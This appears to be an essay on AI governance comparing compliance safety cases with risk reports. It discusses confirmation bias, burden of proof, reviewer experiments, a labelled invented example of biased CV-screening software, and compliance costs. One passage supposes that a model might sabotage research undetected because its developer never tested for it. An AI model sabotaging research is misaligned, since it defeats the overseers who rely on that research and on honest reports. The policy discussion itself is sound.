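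Peter Ladkin, another safety engineer, objected in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* to the name "confirmation bias", which he wanted to reserve for its original meaning. The name matters because the remedy depends on what is going wrong. A writer who honestly overlooks contrary evidence might do better with different instructions, while one who sees the evidence and leaves it out needs to know that somebody else will check the records. The Nimrod inquiry found both problems. Some cases fall between the two. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while formal compliance procedures continued as usual.

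### Greenblatt's argument

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Greenblatt discusses what AI companies should publish about catastrophic risk. His main reasons are:

1. Companies are unlikely to write serious safety cases that hold up against the risks he worries about most.
2. A company that could not write a good case would very probably go ahead anyway.
3. Its staff would therefore be under pressure to write a case that made the company look as good as possible.
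4. Researchers who have to argue that a model is safe will think less clearly about whether it is, and staff will be less likely to look for evidence of danger.

He also thinks a report on compliance alone would be too narrow, because companies' safety policies are so weak and vague.

He would have companies publish risk reports instead. A report would describe incidents, mistakes and broken commitments, include interviews with staff about the risks they expect, and identify where there is too little evidence to rule out a risk. It would not have to reach a conclusion about the level of risk. Outside experts without conflicts of interest would review the report and comment on the redactions. Anthropic's risk reports are fairly similar, but they do reach conclusions.

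Greenblatt's prediction that companies would go ahead anyway matters most here, and it depends on nobody being able to stop them. If a regulator had to accept the case first, as with a British oil platform, a company with a bad case would have to wait. A commenter on Greenblatt's post made a similar point. The prediction is plausible for general-purpose models, because no EU or UK regulator has to approve a case before release, although the European Commission can restrict a model afterwards. It is much less plausible for a machine component that needs a notified body's certificate.

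The claim about how researchers think is a guess, and Greenblatt gives no data for it. He acknowledges that people writing a risk report might also play down their concerns. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report sounded more certain than the internal version, so changing the format does not remove the pressure to play down concerns.

Greenblatt also gives the main objection to his proposal, which is about the burden of proof. Suppose a company has never tested whether its model would sabotage research. It could truthfully write in its risk report that there is no evidence of sabotage and not enough evidence to rule it out, and a busy politician might remember only the first half. In a compliance case, the company would have nothing to support its claim that the risk is acceptable, so it would have failed to show that it met its duty. A company that controls the evidence can benefit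 from not testing when critics have to prove danger, and requiring the company to prove safety removes that benefit.

Greenblatt agrees that the burden should fall on developers, and wants them to announce when they can no longer argue convincingly that their models are safe. But he doubts that the complaint "this safety case was poorly done" would persuade anyone to take strong action. He suggests a company could include a safety case, and criticism of it, in its risk report. This seems better than either document alone, and a company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice has to write the justification anyway.

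### Do the remedies work?

Buhl and colleagues argue that writing the reasoning out in full helps the developer and outsiders spot flaws. It sometimes does. METR could criticise Anthropic's staff survey as weak support because Anthropic had tied the survey to a conclusion. But in the 2014 thread, Andrew Rae, a safety researcher at York, listed questions worth testing, including whether an explicit argument helps or hinders a reviewer looking for weaknesses.

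A diagram of an argument may help a reviewer find a bad inference while making a missing hazard harder to notice. Squair (2014), an engineer, pointed to experiments on fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways something can go wrong. In the best-known experiment, from the 1970s, people looked at a diagram of the reasons a car might not start and hardly noticed when the researchers left out whole branches. Squair saw no reason why diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation would be immune to this effect.

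Another remedy is to have somebody argue the other side. Squair wanted "pitiless non-advocate reviews", and said he would trust a case even more if it argued that the system was unsafe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) makes the milder recommendation that a good case should also examine why the system may be unsafe. The best example comes from Leveson's slides, which describe how a team with no stake in a new US missile defence system looked for ways it could launch a missile by accident. They found so many that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios every component worked as intended, as probably happened on the Nimrod.

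The missile review shows that outsiders can find dangers a project has missed. How much their independence helped is unclear, because they also used a new method of analysis that Leveson had developed, and no second team used the old method for comparison. OpenAI's written dissent has a similar purpose, but it is too new to have produced any results.

Moving the burden of proof to the provider does not reduce bias. If anything, it gives the provider a stronger motive to look for supporting evidence. It is still useful, because a provider with no evidence loses the argument.

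There is some evidence that writing a case can uncover hazards even when the writer hopes to find none. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found "good support" for the view that Britain's offshore regulations had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never before thought about their operations in such a structured way. But the review covered perceived benefits, so it is another collection of opinions. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), who work on safety cases themselves, reject some criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write a case at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a case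 without it.

Rae suggested that the two sides in this dispute design experiments together. For example, they could plant 20 faults in a case, give it to two groups of reviewers, and tell only one group that the system has an excellent safety record. If that group found fewer faults, that would show that expecting a system to be safe makes reviewers worse at finding faults. They could also have one group of writers prepare a compliance case and another a risk report from the same evidence, then count how many of the known problems each group mentioned. This would test Greenblatt's claim directly, and it would cost little compared with building a regulatory regime around the wrong document.

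### Four alternatives for one company

Suppose the applicant-screening company from earlier has 20 employees. As before, its compliance case reports that the software shortlists 20% of men and 18% of women, within the limit of three percentage points. But none of the CVs in its test included a career break. Among real applicants with matching qualifications, the software shortlists 20% of men and only 13% of women, because it marks down people who have taken parental leave. One engineer noticed this during a trial and mentioned it in a message to a colleague, but nobody followed it up. (All the details are invented.)

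A careful reviewer of the compliance case could find the problem by asking why the company thinks its test CVs resemble real ones. The table compares four alternatives.

| Alternative | What it could catch that the compliance case misses | What the compliance case could catch that it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A risk report that weighs both sides | The engineer's observation, if someone interviews the staff | That the company has no good reason for accepting the gap |
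| A fixed rule: on an official set of CVs, women's shortlisting rate must be at least four-fifths of men's | A company limit that is too generous | A problem that the official CVs do not contain |
| Testing by the regulator | Test results that are false or unrepresentative | Poor plans for monitoring and updating the software later |
| Liability after harm | Harm that nobody foresaw | The problem before it harms anyone |

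The risk report does best if the engineer speaks up. But the company could publish the seven-point gap in the report, add reassuring context and keep selling the software. If the same figure appeared in a compliance case, it would contradict the company's own three-point limit, and the company would have to fix the software or defend a higher limit.

How well the fixed rule works depends on how well officials chose the CVs. If the CVs include no career breaks, women's rate is 90% of men's (18/20) and the software passes, but if they do, it is 65% (13/20) and the software fails. Once officials know about the problem, they can catch it at every company at once without reading any arguments. But Buhl and colleagues point out that companies then have little incentive to do more than the rule requires. Giving up rules has disadvantages too. According to Leveson, some of the American companies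 that favoured safety cases hoped to escape strict procedural standards and save money. Wilkinson denies that this was the motive in Britain, where he says the new requirements were neither cheap nor easy to meet.

Direct testing would work very well here because the harm is common and a regulator can measure it safely. If the regulator ran the software on CVs from real applications by 1,000 men and 1,000 women with matching qualifications, it would expect to find a gap of seven points, with a 95% confidence interval of about four to ten. That is clearly above the company's limit, regardless of the argument in the compliance case. Testing would be much less useful for a disaster that might happen once in a million uses, and the regulator would have to test again after each important update.

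One advantage of liability is that a court may be able to make the company hand over the engineer's message. Kierans and colleagues explain that American courts do not always excuse a company for doing what everyone else does. In 1932 a tugboat owner lost a case over cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but that did not excuse the owner, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo. By the same reasoning, the screening company could hardly excuse itself by showing that its competitors' test CVs also left out career breaks, because adding them would have cost almost nothing.

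But a rejected applicant seldom knows why the software rejected her, so she may never sue. The EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. Liability is also weakest for the worst risks, because a company cannot pay for more damage than its assets and insurance cover. American law caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues point out that this cap does not limit the harm an accident can do.

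Liability and compliance cases can support each other. Kierans and colleagues cite interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers suggesting that thorough records of how a nuclear operator manages risk can reduce its liability and help it get insurance. This gives an AI provider a reason to write a good case even if no regulator reads it. But it also gives the provider's lawyers a reason to remove any doubts that a claimant could quote, so a regulator that wants candid cases might have to limit how courts can use them.

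For this company, the best combination is probably an official set of CVs and a short argument about anything they do not cover, with occasional tests by the regulator. A developer of the most capable general-purpose models would need to argue much more, because nobody yet knows what an official test of those models should contain.

### What can a small provider afford?

Buhl and colleagues separate two costs of a safety case. The first is managing risk to a high standard, which is an extra cost only for developers that do not already do so. The second is keeping records and turning them into an argument. Every provider bears this second cost, and it is harder on small companies. A case that took four person-months to write would take up 1.7% of a year's work at a company of 20 people, but less than 0.02% at a company of 2,000.

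There is little evidence about how much providers now spend on compliance. In *From Obligation to Specification*, Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15 practitioners and interviewed ten experts about preparing for the AI Act. Seven of the 15 practitioners spent less than ten hours a month identifying their projects' legal obligations, including those under other laws such as the GDPR, and checking that they met them. Those who made a forecast expected the work to grow considerably once the Act fully applied, some by half or more.

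Most of these organisations were far from able to write a compliance case. Only one had fully implemented its internal requirements and was monitoring them, and none collected evidence automatically. Checklists, tables and wikis were among the most common methods. One participant said the main difficulty was finding the capacity to meet the Act's obligations alongside daily deadlines. Industry interviewees said that this work often got done on a best-effort basis. In the survey, nine of the 15 said cost and effort made it hard to get suitable data for validation.

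The survey is too small to show what a typical company can manage. Ten of the 15 respondents worked for organisations with at least 250 employees, so only five came from the smaller companies that would find the work hardest. Lai and colleagues recruited people through their own networks and warn that the sample leans towards organisations already interested in the Act. Companies that have not started preparing are probably worse off than those surveyed.

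Still, ten hours a month is enough to write and maintain a few pages on the judgements that matter most. The screening company could explain its three-point limit and its choice of test CVs in two pages, and use a checklist for everything else. A shared template would reduce the work further. A 100-page case would take up most of the available hours and might not make anyone think about career breaks.

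The effort should grow with the risk, and a company's size is a poor guide to the risk. If the 20-person company's software screened a million women a year, a seven-point gap would keep 70,000 of them off a shortlist. A much larger company might use AI only to sort its own invoices. Buhl and colleagues think that safety cases are more likely to be worth their cost when the risk is high and developers can afford them. Developers of the most capable models usually meet both conditions, but a small company with a dangerous product meets only the first. The Vectra review mentions suggestions that the cost of safety cases could make one or two offshore operations uneconomic. That would be a good reason to require less for a minor hazard, but if the hazard could kill 100 people, it seems reasonable that a company that cannot afford to justify the risk should not take it.

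Regulators have limited resources too. Leveson reported in 2014 that Norway had about 100 people overseeing 105 offshore installations, and that Britain had roughly one inspector per installation. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58. If American operators had to submit a new case every five years, each inspector would have to judge about 12 a year on top of inspecting installations. She expected such a regime to break down and leave no adequate oversight. A regulator in this position would do better to require full cases from a few high-risk providers and use fixed rules and spot checks for the rest.

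It is harder to decide when a provider should move from the light version to the full one. Greenblatt is sympathetic to requiring full risk reports once AI can speed up algorithmic progress by about 1.5 times, or can do some entry-level technical jobs. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests that the first condition may already hold there, although the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. A commenter objected that such conditions are so imprecise that companies could put off the reports for a long time. A threshold based on computing power is easier to check but is a weaker guide to risk. Greenblatt wants companies to start with trial reports well before anyone has to rely on them, so that they can learn from mistakes while those mistakes do little harm.
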